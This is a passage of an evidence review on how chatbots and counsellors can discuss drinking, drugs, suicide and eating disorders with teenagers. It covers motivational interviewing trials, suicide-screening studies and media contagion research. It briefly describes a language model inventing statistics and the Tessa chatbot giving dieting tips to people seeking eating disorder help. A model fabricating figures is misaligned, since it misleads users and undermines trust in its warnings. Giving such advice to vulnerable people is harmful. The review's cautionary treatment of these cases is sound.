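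Friends' actual behavior also seems to matter, apart from what a teenager believes about it. *The Social Contagion Effect of Marijuana Use among Adolescents* (Ali, Amialchuk and Dwyer, 2011) estimated, from a 1994 survey of American adolescents, that if the share of close friends or classmates who used marijuana rose by ten percentage points, a teenager's own chance of using it rose by about five points. Teenagers choose friends who are like them, so the researchers tried to isolate the friends' influence using differences in the friends' home lives, such as whether they could easily get alcohol or cigarettes at home. This method assumes that a friend's home affects a teenager only through the friend's marijuana use. Teenagers spend time at each other's homes, so the assumption is doubtful and the estimate may be too high.

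When drinking really is common among a girl's friends, the chatbot can leave out the comparison and talk about the risks and her own plans. It could also mention a trend that is true and relevant. The share of tenth-graders who drank in the past year fell from 65% in 1997 to 24% in 2025, and Schultz and colleagues (2018) mention early evidence that people are drawn to a behaviour that is still uncommon but quickly becoming more popular. The trend must be current, though. Nicotine use among twelfth-graders had been falling for years, then rose from 17% to 22% in 2025.

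When the girl going to the party says "everyone" is taking MDMA, she might mean the whole group or two loud friends. The chatbot can ask who has actually said they will take it and whether anyone is planning not to. If one friend isn't taking it, the girl learns that not everyone in her group is, and she has someone to stay with at the party. If they all are, a national statistic won't change that, and the chatbot should concentrate on the danger and on what to do if someone becomes ill.

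### When a model invents the statistic

A language model can produce a believable percentage without a source for it. If it invents a high figure for teenage drinking, it creates the misperception that norms programmes try to correct. An invented low figure is a lie even if it discourages drinking, and a teenager who checks it has good reason to distrust the chatbot's other warnings.

Real figures can also be out of date. In 2020, 31% of tenth-graders had vaped nicotine in the past year, and by 2025 only 14% had. A 15-year-old who asks a model trained mostly on articles from the height of the vaping scare could get a figure twice as high as the current one. Figures from one country may be wrong for another, and a national survey can't show how many students at a particular school drink.

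A company could give the model a short list of current survey figures, each with its country, age group and period, or have the model look up a figure before quoting it. Without a reliable figure, the model should make no claim about what most teenagers do. It can still tell the girl that she doesn't have to take MDMA just because her friends are taking it, which is true however many teenagers take it.

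## Does a non-judgmental approach work better than a lecture?

In trials, motivational interviewing, the best-tested non-judgmental method, has slightly reduced young people's drinking but made no clear difference to their use of illegal drugs. When researchers compared it with a calm talk about drugs, teenagers usually did about as well after either. A kinder tone may still matter because a teenager who plans to take MDMA may not tell anyone she thinks will scold her, and they can't help her if they don't know.

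### Three meanings of "non-judgmental"

Suppose the girl tells a school nurse about the party. The nurse might avoid shaming her by not treating the plan as a sign that she is stupid or bad. The nurse might hold back advice the girl hasn't asked for. Or the nurse might express no disapproval of taking MDMA, as if it were a matter of taste. People call all of these "non-judgmental", so evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for the others.

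In practice, advice and shaming often occur separately. "I'm glad you told me. A pill like that could put you in hospital, and I'd much rather you didn't take it" is advice she didn't ask for and shows clear disapproval of the plan, but it doesn't shame her. A nurse could also shame her without giving any advice, just by looking disgusted.

Doctors who recommend a non-judgmental style still want young people to hear about the danger. The American Academy of Pediatrics tells doctors whose young patients have a mild or moderate drug problem to explain the medical harms and give "clear advice to quit", and it suggests motivational interviewing as a way to do this. MDedge's *Addressing adolescent substance use requires establishing consistent procedures* quotes a speaker at the academy's 2020 conference who said that motivational interviewing is a way of delivering an intervention, not the intervention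 itself. A company that wants its chatbot to use this style still has to decide what the chatbot should say about MDMA.

### How motivational interviewing works

The psychologist William Miller described motivational interviewing in 1983 as a way to counsel problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. They assumed that many people with a risky habit have mixed feelings about it. If a counsellor argues for quitting, such people tend to argue against it and may convince themselves. The counsellor therefore tries to get them to make the case for change.

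For example, a 16-year-old who smokes cannabis most evenings sees a school counsellor because his mother insisted. The counsellor starts with an open question, one he can't answer with yes or no: "What does smoking do for you?" He says that it helps him sleep and that his mother is overreacting. The counsellor replies with a reflection, a restatement of what the boy seems to mean: "It gets you to sleep, and you're tired of hearing that it's a problem." That leaves him little to argue with, so he keeps talking and mentions that he has missed football practice twice this month because he couldn't get up.

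The counsellor now offers an affirmation, which is honest recognition of a strength or an effort, rather than telling him that cannabis is ruining his football: "You've stuck with the team for three years, so it obviously matters to you." The counsellor then asks permission before informing: "Would you like to hear what's known about cannabis and sleep?" He shrugs and says yes. The counsellor explains that cannabis can help people fall asleep, that this often wears off with nightly use, and that sleep can be poor for a few weeks after stopping. The counsellor adds, "I think smoking most nights at your age is risky. What do you make of that?" He says he could probably skip it the night before practice. The counsellor closes with a summary: "So it helps you fall asleep, and you don't like people nagging you about it. You've also missed two practices because of it, and you think you could skip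 it on those nights."

Counsellors call his remarks about sleep and his mother sustain talk, or speech in favour of carrying on as before. His remarks about the missed practices and the nights he could skip are change talk, or speech in favour of changing. Change talk includes people saying that they want to change, could change, have reasons to change or plan to change. The counsellor acknowledges the sustain talk but asks more about the change talk.

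Motivational interviewing is not neutral, because the counsellor wants a young client to smoke less and steers the conversation that way, while leaving the decision to him. The counsellor normally asks permission before giving advice, but if the client is about to drive home high, the counsellor should tell him not to, whether or not he wants to hear it.

### Effects on drinking and drug use

The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination's *Effectiveness of motivational interviewing interventions for adolescent substance use behavior change* is a critical summary of a widely cited 2011 meta-analysis by Jensen and colleagues, which pooled 21 studies with 5,431 people aged 12 to 23 and found an average effect of 0.17. According to the summary, Jensen's team did not assess the quality of the studies, and some of the study designs may have made motivational interviewing look more effective than it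 is.

The results for illegal drugs are worse. The European Union Drugs Agency's *Motivational interviewing to reduce illicit drug use in adolescents* rates the method's effectiveness as unknown. It relies on a 2016 meta-analysis by Li and colleagues, who found almost no effect on drug use in ten trials with 1,466 participants. The effect on attitudes was 0.44, so this is another case of attitudes changing without a change in behaviour.

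Cochrane's *Motivational interviewing (MI) for preventing alcohol misuse in young adults* covers 84 trials with 22,872 people, whose average age ranged from 15 to 24. Most trials took place in colleges, used a single session and followed people for about a year. The table puts the three reviews side by side, with positive numbers for improvement:

| Review | Outcome | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
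|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Smoking, drinking and drug use together | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.25 |
| Jensen and colleagues | Smoking | 0.31 | 0.11 to 0.50 |
| Jensen and colleagues | Alcohol and drugs | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| Li and colleagues | Illegal drugs | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.17 |
| Cochrane | Amount of alcohol, after four months or more | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| Cochrane | Binge drinking, after four months or more | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.09 |

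An effect of 0.11 would cut a student's drinking from 13.7 drinks a week to 12.5, about the same reduction that social norms messages achieved. The Cochrane reviewers thought this too small to matter in practice. Longer sessions worked no better than short ones. The effects also seem to fade. In the studies that Jensen's team pooled, the average effect was 0.32 within six months and 0.13 after that.

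Younger drinkers may benefit somewhat more. In *Brief alcohol interventions for adolescents and young adults* (2015), a meta-analysis that also included other kinds of short counselling, the effect size for drinking was 0.27 for 11- to 18-year-olds and 0.17 for young adults. *Adolescent Substance Use Screening in the Emergency Department* cites a pooled analysis of 22 trials in which teenagers who had motivational interviewing drank on about one day fewer a month than those who had usual care, but used cannabis on just as many days. Several American medical bodies recommend brief motivational interviewing as the first response to a teenager who screens positive for drug or alcohol use, and the alcohol results give that recommendation some support.

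A stricter US government review found less evidence that motivational interviewing works. The Title IV-E Prevention Services Clearinghouse's *Motivational Interviewing* covers 33 findings on young people's substance use from five studies. None was clearly favourable or unfavourable, and the average effect was −0.01.

#### A large Danish trial

New evidence about teenagers is accumulating slowly. A 2025 review by Hogue and colleagues found only five new trials comparing treatments for teenagers with drug or alcohol problems, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's summary, *Evidence Base on Outpatient Behavioral Treatments for Adolescent Substance Use, Update 2018-2023*.

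The most informative recent trial comes from Denmark, where students commonly drink at school parties. *Three-Arm Randomized Controlled Trial of Motivational Interviewing for Adolescent Drinking in Denmark* (Vallentin-Holbech, Dash and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,766 students, aged about 17, at 16 schools. Eleven schools tightened their alcohol policies and held a meeting for parents. The researchers randomly chose about half the classes in those schools to also receive two one-hour sessions of motivational interviewing in small groups. The other five schools changed nothing.

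Six months after the trial began, students in the classes with motivational interviewing had cut their drinking by 2.4 drinks a month more than students in the other classes at the same schools. They had started at around 28 drinks a month. This extra benefit was gone at nine months and at twelve. Students from different classes mix at the same parties, which could have hidden part of the benefit. About 77% of students liked the sessions. The school policies and parent meetings seemed to help for longer, though students at the five unchanged schools drank less at the start, and some of the later increase in their drinking may just be catching up.

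#### Trials in doctors' surgeries

A doctor's appointment is more like a private question to an AI system than a school session is. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors, concluded in *Illicit Drug Use in Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults* (2020) that there was too little evidence to recommend for or against counselling to prevent young people's drug use. According to Medical Xpress (2020), its reviewers pooled 26 trials with 17,811 young people and found no significant effect. Not all of this counselling was motivational interviewing.

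*Brief Motivational Interviewing Intervention To Reduce Alcohol and Marijuana Use* (D'Amico, Parast and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the better trials. Researchers screened 12- to 18-year-olds at four American clinics and randomly assigned 294 at-risk teenagers to either a 15- to 20-minute conversation or a brochure. The conversation covered the pros and cons of drinking and cannabis, what their friends did, and how ready they felt to change. A year later, the two groups drank and used cannabis about equally often, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates programmes. But the teenagers who had the conversation reported fewer bad consequences, such as doing something they regretted after drinking.

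The counselled teenagers may have learned to drink more carefully, which would be a gain even if they didn't drink less. The differences could also plausibly be due to chance, because the researchers tested many outcomes and these only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Poor delivery is unlikely to explain why the counselled teenagers drank as often as the others, because the counsellors were skilled and 91% of the teenagers were satisfied.

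A Swiss team trained family doctors to counsel patients aged 15 to 24 about binge drinking and cannabis. HealthDay's *Young binge drinkers may not need special counseling from family docs* reports that excessive use fell by 28% in a year among these doctors' patients, but it fell just as much among the patients of untrained doctors.

Walton, Resko and colleagues studied 714 American teenagers who had never used cannabis (*A randomized controlled trial testing the efficacy of a brief cannabis universal prevention programme*). Some talked to a therapist, some used a computer program with an animated therapist, and some got only a brochure. Over the next year, 24% of the brochure group used cannabis, compared with 17% of the computer group. The therapist group did not differ clearly from the brochure group. The trial was too small to show that the computer worked better than the therapist, and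 the program followed a script, unlike a language model. But the result suggests that a human listener isn't always essential. Both versions told teenagers how their use compared with their peers' and what cannabis could lead to, including injury and arrest. The researchers wanted this information given in a "matter-of-fact, non-judgmental manner" that also raised concern.

### Motivational interviewing compared with drug information

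Much of the evidence for motivational interviewing comes from comparisons with groups that received very little help. In *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing*, which covers 119 studies of people of all ages, Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues found an average effect of 0.28 against weak comparison groups. To learn whether the method works better than a lecture, researchers have to compare the two directly.

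Jim McCambridge and colleagues tested motivational interviewing, a non-judgmental style of counselling, with students at further education colleges in London. In their first trial, 200 young drug users had either one session of it or their usual classes. After three months, the effect size for the reduction in cannabis use was 0.75, which is unusually large, but the team later reported that most of the benefit had disappeared within a year.

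McCambridge, Slym and Strang (2008), in *Randomized controlled trial of motivational interviewing compared with drug information and advice*, gave 326 weekly cannabis users one session of either motivational interviewing or information and advice. They found no difference between the two groups after three or six months. The counsellors did not follow the motivational interviewing method very closely, and some got better results than others. Even so, the researchers suggested that plain advice might be effective in its own right.

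In a third trial, motivational interviewing did worse than a lesson. McCambridge, Hunt and colleagues, in *Cluster randomised trial of the effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing for universal prevention*, included 416 students whether or not they used drugs. One group had individual motivational interviews, while the other had an ordinary lesson with a quiz, a discussion and leaflets. Over a year, 14 students in the interview group started using cannabis, compared with 4 in the lesson group. The numbers are small, and the researchers doubted that the lesson had prevented cannabis use. But motivational interviewing is meant to resolve mixed feelings, so it has little to offer students who aren't tempted to use drugs.

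The result was slightly better in Seattle, where 310 regular cannabis users volunteered for what the University of Washington's *Two talks with teens leads to less marijuana use* (2011) calls a "non-finger wagging" approach. *Randomized controlled trial of motivational enhancement therapy with nontreatment-seeking adolescent cannabis users* (Walker, Stephens and colleagues, 2011) compared these motivational sessions with educational ones. After three months, the motivational group used cannabis on fewer days than the educational group, but reported just as many problems from it. After a year, the groups were equal. According to *Brief interventions for cannabis use in emerging adults*, Carney and colleagues' Cochrane review of school trials similarly found that short counselling reduced cannabis use compared with a questionnaire alone (effect size 0.54, from two small trials), but not compared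 with information.

None of these comparisons involved a lecture in the everyday sense. The staff who gave information were probably polite, and the teenagers in the Seattle trial had chosen to come. So motivational interviewing seems to work little better than politely given information, but these comparisons give no reason to think scolding works as well as either.

### Does confrontation make people argue back?

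In 1993, Miller and colleagues tested a style closer to scolding. They randomly assigned 42 adult problem drinkers to a confrontational counsellor, an empathetic one or a waiting list. The confrontational style produced more resistance, but the two styles had about the same overall effect on drinking. However, the more a counsellor confronted a client in the recorded sessions, the more the client was drinking a year later. The correlation was very high, at 0.65.

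Later researchers coded recorded sessions turn by turn. They labelled each counsellor remark by type, such as question, reflection or confrontation, and each reply as change talk, sustain talk or neither, then counted which kinds of reply followed which kinds of remark. Moyers and Martin did this in 2006 with 38 sessions for adult drinkers. Remarks that fit motivational interviewing were more often followed by change talk, while confrontation, unrequested advice and similar remarks were more often followed by resistance.

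What people say in a session also weakly predicts what they do later. Magill and colleagues (2018) pooled studies of this link and found a correlation of −0.16 between the proportion of change talk and later risky behaviour. Sustain talk predicted outcomes better, with a correlation of 0.19 with worse outcomes, while the amount of change talk alone did not reliably predict them. In a study of 54 homeless adolescents, Baer and colleagues (2008) also found that the few who said they didn't want to change or couldn't were much less likely to cut down over the next three months.

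Clients' readiness to change could also explain these correlations. A boy who already wants to quit will talk about quitting and then quit, whatever the counsellor does. Clients' resistance may also cause counsellors to lose patience and confront them. McCambridge, Day and colleagues (2011) coded 75 sessions from the London trials for *Fidelity to Motivational Interviewing and subsequent cannabis cessation among adolescents*. Teenagers were more likely to quit cannabis when the counsellor had captured the spirit of motivational interviewing and used more reflections that went beyond the teenager's own words. This finding has the same problem, because it is easier to counsel well when the client is ready to change.

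Experiments show that a counsellor's style affects how clients respond. In 1985, Patterson and Forgatch had therapists alternate within sessions between their usual style and one with more teaching and confronting. The clients, mothers of children with behaviour problems, became less cooperative each time the teaching and confronting increased. Glynn and Moyers (2010) used the same design with students who drank, and got more change talk when counsellors tried to draw it out. It is much less certain that getting a teenager to say "I could skip it before practice" makes him skip it, since nobody can randomly assign what he says and means. Mutschler, Naccarato and colleagues (2018), in *Realist-informed review of motivational interviewing for adolescent health behaviors*, also describe the mechanism as poorly understood.

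### What people hide from someone who may judge them

The clearest survey on this concerns adults. Levy and colleagues (2018) asked two American samples, with average ages of about 36 and 61, whether they had ever kept relevant information from a doctor. Most had, and of those, 82% in the younger sample and 64% in the older one said they didn't want the doctor to judge or lecture them. Nearly as many said they didn't want to hear how harmful the behaviour was. A gentle tone can remove the fear of a lecture, but some people apparently avoid the facts themselves, which is a practical reason to ask permission before sharing those facts.

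There is less evidence about teenagers. Gulliver and colleagues (2010) reviewed 22 studies of why young people don't seek help with their mental health and found that stigma and embarrassment were among the main reasons. Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) write in *A medical peer-delivered intervention comprising brief motivational interviewing via instant-messaging interaction* that most young people who misuse drugs hesitate to seek help because they worry that staff will judge them, lack expertise, expose their personal information or tell their parents.

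A kind tone doesn't address teenagers' fear that a parent will find out. In a 1997 experiment, Ford and colleagues played Californian teenagers a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 47% said they would be willing to discuss sex, drugs and their mental health, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. The share willing to come back rose more, from 53% to 67%. Researchers could test a shaming doctor against a friendly one in the same way, which would be more useful here than another survey.

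It is also unclear whether motivational interviewing keeps teenagers coming back. *Culturally enhancing a group-based motivational interviewing substance use prevention program* cites evidence from a university clinic that clients missed fewer sessions with this approach. In Seattle, however, Walker and colleagues offered every participant up to four more sessions, and few took them up after either kind of talk.

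The evidence on behaviour suggests that a company can expect the full counselling method to reduce drinking slightly for some months, but probably not to reduce drug use any more than a polite explanation would. The case for avoiding shame is stronger, because doing so has no downside and a shamed teenager may stop answering. If the girl has told the chatbot about the pill and it replied without contempt, she is more likely to write again when her friend starts to overheat. This is a reasonable inference from how people behave with their doctors, but nobody has tested it in this situation.

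## Can talking about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders make things worse?

Asking a teenager whether she is thinking about suicide does not seem to put the idea in her head. Describing a suicide can be dangerous, because more people kill themselves after the news covers a celebrity's suicide, especially by the method the celebrity used. Teaching whole classes about mental health has had mixed results, with fewer suicide attempts in some trials and slightly more distress in others. People call all three "talking about suicide", so a parent or a company that has heard about copycat deaths may be afraid to ask a teenager whether she is thinking about suicide.

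### Asking about suicide

*Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005), by Madelyn Gould and colleagues, was the first direct test of whether screening for suicide risk does harm. The researchers gave 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State two surveys, two days apart. In a random half of the classes, the first survey included questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The second survey included questions about suicidal thoughts for everyone.

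| Measure | Got the questions first | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average distress score just after the first survey | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Average distress score two days later | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Share with depressive feelings | 13.3% | 11.0% |
| Share with suicidal thoughts after the first survey | 4.7% | 3.9% |

The students who got the questions did slightly worse on all four measures, but chance could easily produce differences of this size. A rough calculation from the last row, which ignores that the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students, gives a range from about one fewer to about two more students with suicidal thoughts per hundred. The trial therefore makes a large harmful effect very unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

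The results were more reassuring for students who were already struggling, the group adults worry most about asking. Depressed students who got the questions were less distressed than depressed students who did not, and students who had attempted suicide before were less suicidal if they got the questions. An article on PsychiatryOnline reports that 18.9% of depressed students who got the questions had suicidal thoughts, compared with 23.8% of those who did not. Gould suggested that the questions may have relieved students who were afraid to raise the subject. The researchers examined several subgroups, so this benefit is less certain than the finding of no obvious harm.

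Later reviews had similar findings to the trial. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm. *What's the harm in asking?* also covered self-harm. It pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who were not, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-harm or distress. It recommended more good trials before treating the question as settled.

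*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) found that, across 18 studies, suicidal thoughts fell slightly after people answered questions about suicide or saw related material (g = −0.13). The fall was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. But the analysis compared people's answers before and after, so some of the fall may reflect people who felt unusually bad at the start returning to their usual mood (regression to the mean).

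A chatbot might ask the same teenager about suicide many times. *Asking preadolescents about suicide* tested repeated questions with 194 children aged 8 to 12 over a year. According to the National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*, children with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour who answered the questions one week were no more likely to report such thoughts the next (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.47). *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* also found no worsening overall over four weeks, but a few participants gave negative feedback. If a teenager says she is tired of the question, the chatbot should take that seriously.

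The wording of the question matters too. In *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*, McCabe, Bergen and colleagues (2023) video-recorded 46 conversations between clinicians and emergency patients to find out which questions help people disclose self-harm and which deter them. "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" makes it hard to say yes. If a 15-year-old writes that everyone would be better off without her, a chatbot can ask, "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" This shows her that it understood what she might mean and that she can answer truthfully.

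The evidence removes the main objection to asking, but it doesn't show that asking is enough, and none of these studies tested a chatbot's questions. In a school screening programme, staff can find a student who says yes, whereas a chatbot often has only the conversation and a crisis line to offer.

### Describing a suicide

Researchers call copycat suicides the Werther effect, after a novel that Goethe published in 1774. Its hero kills himself, and people at the time believed that young men across Europe had imitated him. The modern evidence mostly concerns news reports. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a meta-analysis from 2020, based their main results on 20 studies that compared the number of suicides before and after news coverage:

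| Type of coverage | Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.18 |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by the same method | 1.30 | 1.18 to 1.44 |
| Suicide in general, per extra article | All suicides | 1.002 | 0.997 to 1.008 |

A rate ratio of 1.13 means 113 deaths where researchers would have expected 100. A typical study counted deaths for about a month after the coverage. Researchers can't randomly assign countries to hear about a celebrity's death, and studies that found an effect were probably more likely to be published, so the true increase may be smaller. But the larger rise in deaths by the same method is hard to explain without imitation. The last row gives no sign that merely mentioning suicide in an article causes deaths, though harmful and helpful articles could cancel out in that average.

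#### Stories of people who coped

Some articles about suicide seem to help. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, studied 497 articles that mentioned suicide in Austria's 11 largest newspapers over six months. For each article, they looked at regions where the newspaper had many readers and compared the suicide rate in the week from publication with the rate in an earlier week. The rate tended to fall after articles about people who had thought about suicide but not acted on it. They named this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who gives up his plan to die when three boys remind him that he has other options.

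The correlation was weak (−0.15), and only 26 articles were mainly about suicidal thoughts. The same study also found that suicides tended to rise after articles that quoted experts or gave contact details for a support service. The researchers noticed that these articles often contained alarming material as well, such as talk of a suicide epidemic, and the link with contact details was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for other features. This is poor evidence that helpline numbers cause suicides, but a company shouldn't assume that adding one makes a lurid reply safe.

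Trials have since tested recovery stories on individuals. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues pooled six of these trials in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (2022). Among 569 people who were vulnerable to suicide, those who got a recovery story had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards than those who got an unrelated story (a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, interval 0.04 to 0.39). The trials did not show that the stories made people more willing to seek help, and the longest follow-up was four weeks.

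Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) ran one further trial with teenagers, reported in *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*. They showed 299 people aged 14 to 19 a five-minute video in which a 17-year-old boy talked about either getting through a suicidal crisis or staying fit. Scores on a questionnaire about reasons for living improved slightly more after the video about the crisis, by 0.09 points on a six-point scale. The gap was the same size four weeks later but was no longer statistically significant. Only 82 participants were under 18, although the researchers saw a similar pattern in them.

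Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) write in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* that stories about coping can prevent suicides. The trials support only the weaker claim that such stories ease suicidal thoughts a little for a short time. A chatbot that tells one should tell a true one about a real person, because it has no suicidal crisis of its own to describe, and a teenager who discovers that it made up a survivor may feel more alone.

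#### The dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

In 2017, Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a high school girl who kills herself and the classmates she blames for it. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues compared American suicide rates after the release with a forecast based on earlier years. They found more suicides than expected among boys aged 10 to 17, but not among girls of the same age.

Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, objected that suicide among young people had been rising for years and had risen unusually fast among young men in 2017. After he removed these trends, boys' suicides were still high in April, the first month after the release of *13 Reasons Why*, but they had been just as high in March, before viewers could watch the series. Girls' suicides rose slightly in April, but chance could explain the increase.

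Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, answered that boys account for most suicides at this age and could also identify with the girl's distress. In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, Romer replied that they were now attributing as much influence to the advertising for the series as to the series itself. His point about March is good, so the finding for boys is weak evidence that the series caused deaths. But this doesn't show that the series was safe, since monthly national figures could easily miss harm to a small number of viewers.

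Viewers may also have reacted in opposite ways. In a survey Romer describes, some vulnerable viewers who watched the whole second season felt less suicidal than people who had not watched it, while vulnerable viewers who stopped partway seemed to do worse. They may have stopped because they already felt bad. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 articles on the series, found reports of less stigma and more help-seeking as well as reports of more self-harm, nearly all from studies with weak methods.

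#### Guidelines for young people

Journalists have had guidelines on reporting suicide for decades, but teenagers also write about it to each other. In 2018, an Australian team published #chatsafe, the first such guidelines for teenagers. *The #chatsafe project. Developing guidelines to help young people communicate safely* explains that the guidelines discourage graphic descriptions or images of suicide methods and locations. They also advise against the phrases "committed suicide", which makes suicide sound like a crime, and "successful suicide attempt".

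In *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online*, Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023) added advice on self-harm, livestreams and online communities. They drew up hundreds of possible recommendations from research and discussions, then asked 29 professionals and 74 young people which to keep, which left 191 in the final version. Most of the young people had experience of self-harm or suicide, which makes them good judges of what is hurtful. But the panel's agreement is much weaker evidence than a trial, and it can't show which of the 191 recommendations save lives.

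Chatbots still have strong reason to leave out details of suicide methods. Suicides by a particular method rise after coverage of that method, and a distressed teenager rarely needs to know how someone died. This applies to stories and schoolwork too. With a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet*, a chatbot can fully discuss why the lovers die and who might have stopped them without describing how they do it. A chatbot should also avoid presenting a suicide as the natural result of one event, such as a break-up, or as something that finally made other people sorry.

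### Teaching whole classes about mental health

A school lesson on suicide reaches every pupil, including the many who have never thought about it. In 2005, Wellbery noted in *Tips from Other Journals* that some school suicide prevention programmes had no benefit and might do harm, and distinguished them from screening. Results since then have been better but uneven.

Aseltine, James and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program*, randomly assigned 4,133 students at nine American high schools to the Signs of Suicide programme or a control group. About three months later, significantly fewer students in the programme than in the control group reported a suicide attempt. *Addressing help-seeking, stigma and risk factors for suicidality in secondary schools* reports that the German programme HEYLiFE had no clear effect on severe suicidal thoughts or attempts, but did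 not seem to cause any. During the trial, staff interviewed 46 students who had reported acute suicidal thoughts, 22 from the programme and 24 from the control group, and none of the interviews linked those thoughts to the lessons.

The best evidence in favour of such lessons comes from the Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe (SEYLE) trial, which Danuta Wasserman and colleagues published in 2015. It included about 11,000 pupils, most of them around 15, at 168 schools in ten countries. One group of schools got Youth Aware of Mental Health, a five-hour programme in which pupils role-played stressful situations and discussed depression, suicidal thoughts and how to help a friend. Over the next year, 0.70% of those pupils made a suicide attempt, compared with 1.51% in the control schools (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85).

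That is about eight fewer pupils in every thousand, which would be a large effect for five hours of lessons. The estimate is based on only 48 pupils who attempted suicide, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The analysis also left out pupils who had already attempted suicide or recently had severe suicidal thoughts, so it provides little evidence of how the lessons affected them.

#### Lessons that did nothing or made pupils feel worse

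Other lessons teach pupils to manage their emotions. MYRIAD, a British trial published by Willem Kuyken and colleagues in 2022, compared mindfulness lessons with ordinary teaching for more than 8,000 pupils who were 11 to 13 at the start. A year later, the mindfulness lessons had not reduced depression or improved behaviour or well-being. This may be because many pupils hardly practised at home. A further analysis suggested the lessons might be a bad idea for pupils who already had symptoms.

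WISE Teens, an eight-week Australian course, taught about a thousand young teenagers skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who have great difficulty controlling their emotions. Just after the course, the teenagers reported more depression and anxiety, and worse relationships with their parents, than pupils who had ordinary lessons. Six months later, most of these differences had disappeared, but the teenagers still reported worse relationships with their parents.

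Other group programmes in schools have had negative outcomes. In 2023, the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed a possible reason, the prevalence inflation hypothesis. They accept that awareness campaigns help some people recognise a real illness. But they suspect that the campaigns also lead others to interpret ordinary distress as an illness, and that this can make the distress worse.

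For example, a 13-year-old feels sick before class presentations. After a lesson on anxiety disorders, she decides she has one. She watches for symptoms and notices more. Her teacher lets her skip the next presentation, so she never finds out she could have got through it, and she is more frightened of the one after that. By then she may have a real problem, which seems to confirm the label.

This is plausible, but neither MYRIAD nor WISE Teens tested it. Both courses taught skills more than diagnoses, and pupils who learn to notice their feelings may report more bad ones without feeling any worse. SEYLE is some evidence against a sweeping version of the hypothesis, since its pupils discussed depression and suicide and made fewer attempts. But it measured suicidal thoughts and attempts, so the same kind of lesson might prevent some attempts and still lead other pupils to see their bad moods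 as an illness. The teaching also differed, as pupils in SEYLE mostly worked through situations from their own lives.

A chatbot should be careful with labels for the same reason. If a 14-year-old writes that she has been crying since her best friend dropped her on Monday and asks whether she has depression, the chatbot can say that a few awful days after losing a friend are common. It can add that a doctor would want to know if the sadness lasted for weeks or kept her from sleeping, eating or going to school. This takes her seriously without diagnosing her. The chatbot also shouldn't tell her that she definitely doesn't have depression, because it isn't in a position to diagnose it or rule it out.

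### Eating disorders

In 1997, Traci Mann and colleagues published a trial of a prevention programme for first-year women at an American university. Two students who had recovered from eating disorders described their experiences and gave information about the illness. At follow-up, women who had attended had slightly more symptoms than those who had not.

The researchers thought that the programme's two aims conflicted. It presented eating disorders as common and nothing to be ashamed of so that women who were already ill would seek help, but it also needed to make the disorders unattractive to keep the others healthy. Two likeable students who had recovered may have made the illness look normal and survivable. One trial with a small difference doesn't prove this, but #Tamojunto, the Brazilian alcohol course, had a similar problem when it gave 12-year-olds advice better suited to people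 who already drank.

Eric Stice and colleagues took a different approach with the programme now known as the Body Project. In it, girls who are unhappy with their bodies argue against the idea that women should be thin. They might write to a younger girl about the harm of pursuing that ideal, or role-play talking a friend out of it. After arguing against the ideal in front of others, they should find it uncomfortable to keep believing in it, a discomfort psychologists call cognitive dissonance.

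In a trial of 481 girls and young women published in 2008, about 6% of those in the Body Project developed an eating disorder or serious symptoms of one within three years, compared with 15% of those who only filled in questionnaires. A programme that encouraged small, lasting improvements in diet and exercise did about as well, so dissonance may not be the only approach that works. The Body Project hardly needs to describe eating disorders, which avoids the problem that Mann's team suspected.

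A chatbot could use some of these methods. If a girl asks how to get thin before summer, it could ask her who benefits when girls her age feel fat, or what she would tell her younger sister. It should leave out target weights, calorie limits and accounts of how ill people lost weight, since she could follow them or try to outdo them. Nobody has shown that arguing privately with a chatbot works like arguing publicly with other girls. Stice's programme was also for prevention, and a girl who is already starving herself needs treatment. A chatbot intended to help can still give harmful advice, as Tessa did when it gave dieting tips to people who had gone to an eating disorder charity for help.

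### Bringing at-risk teenagers together

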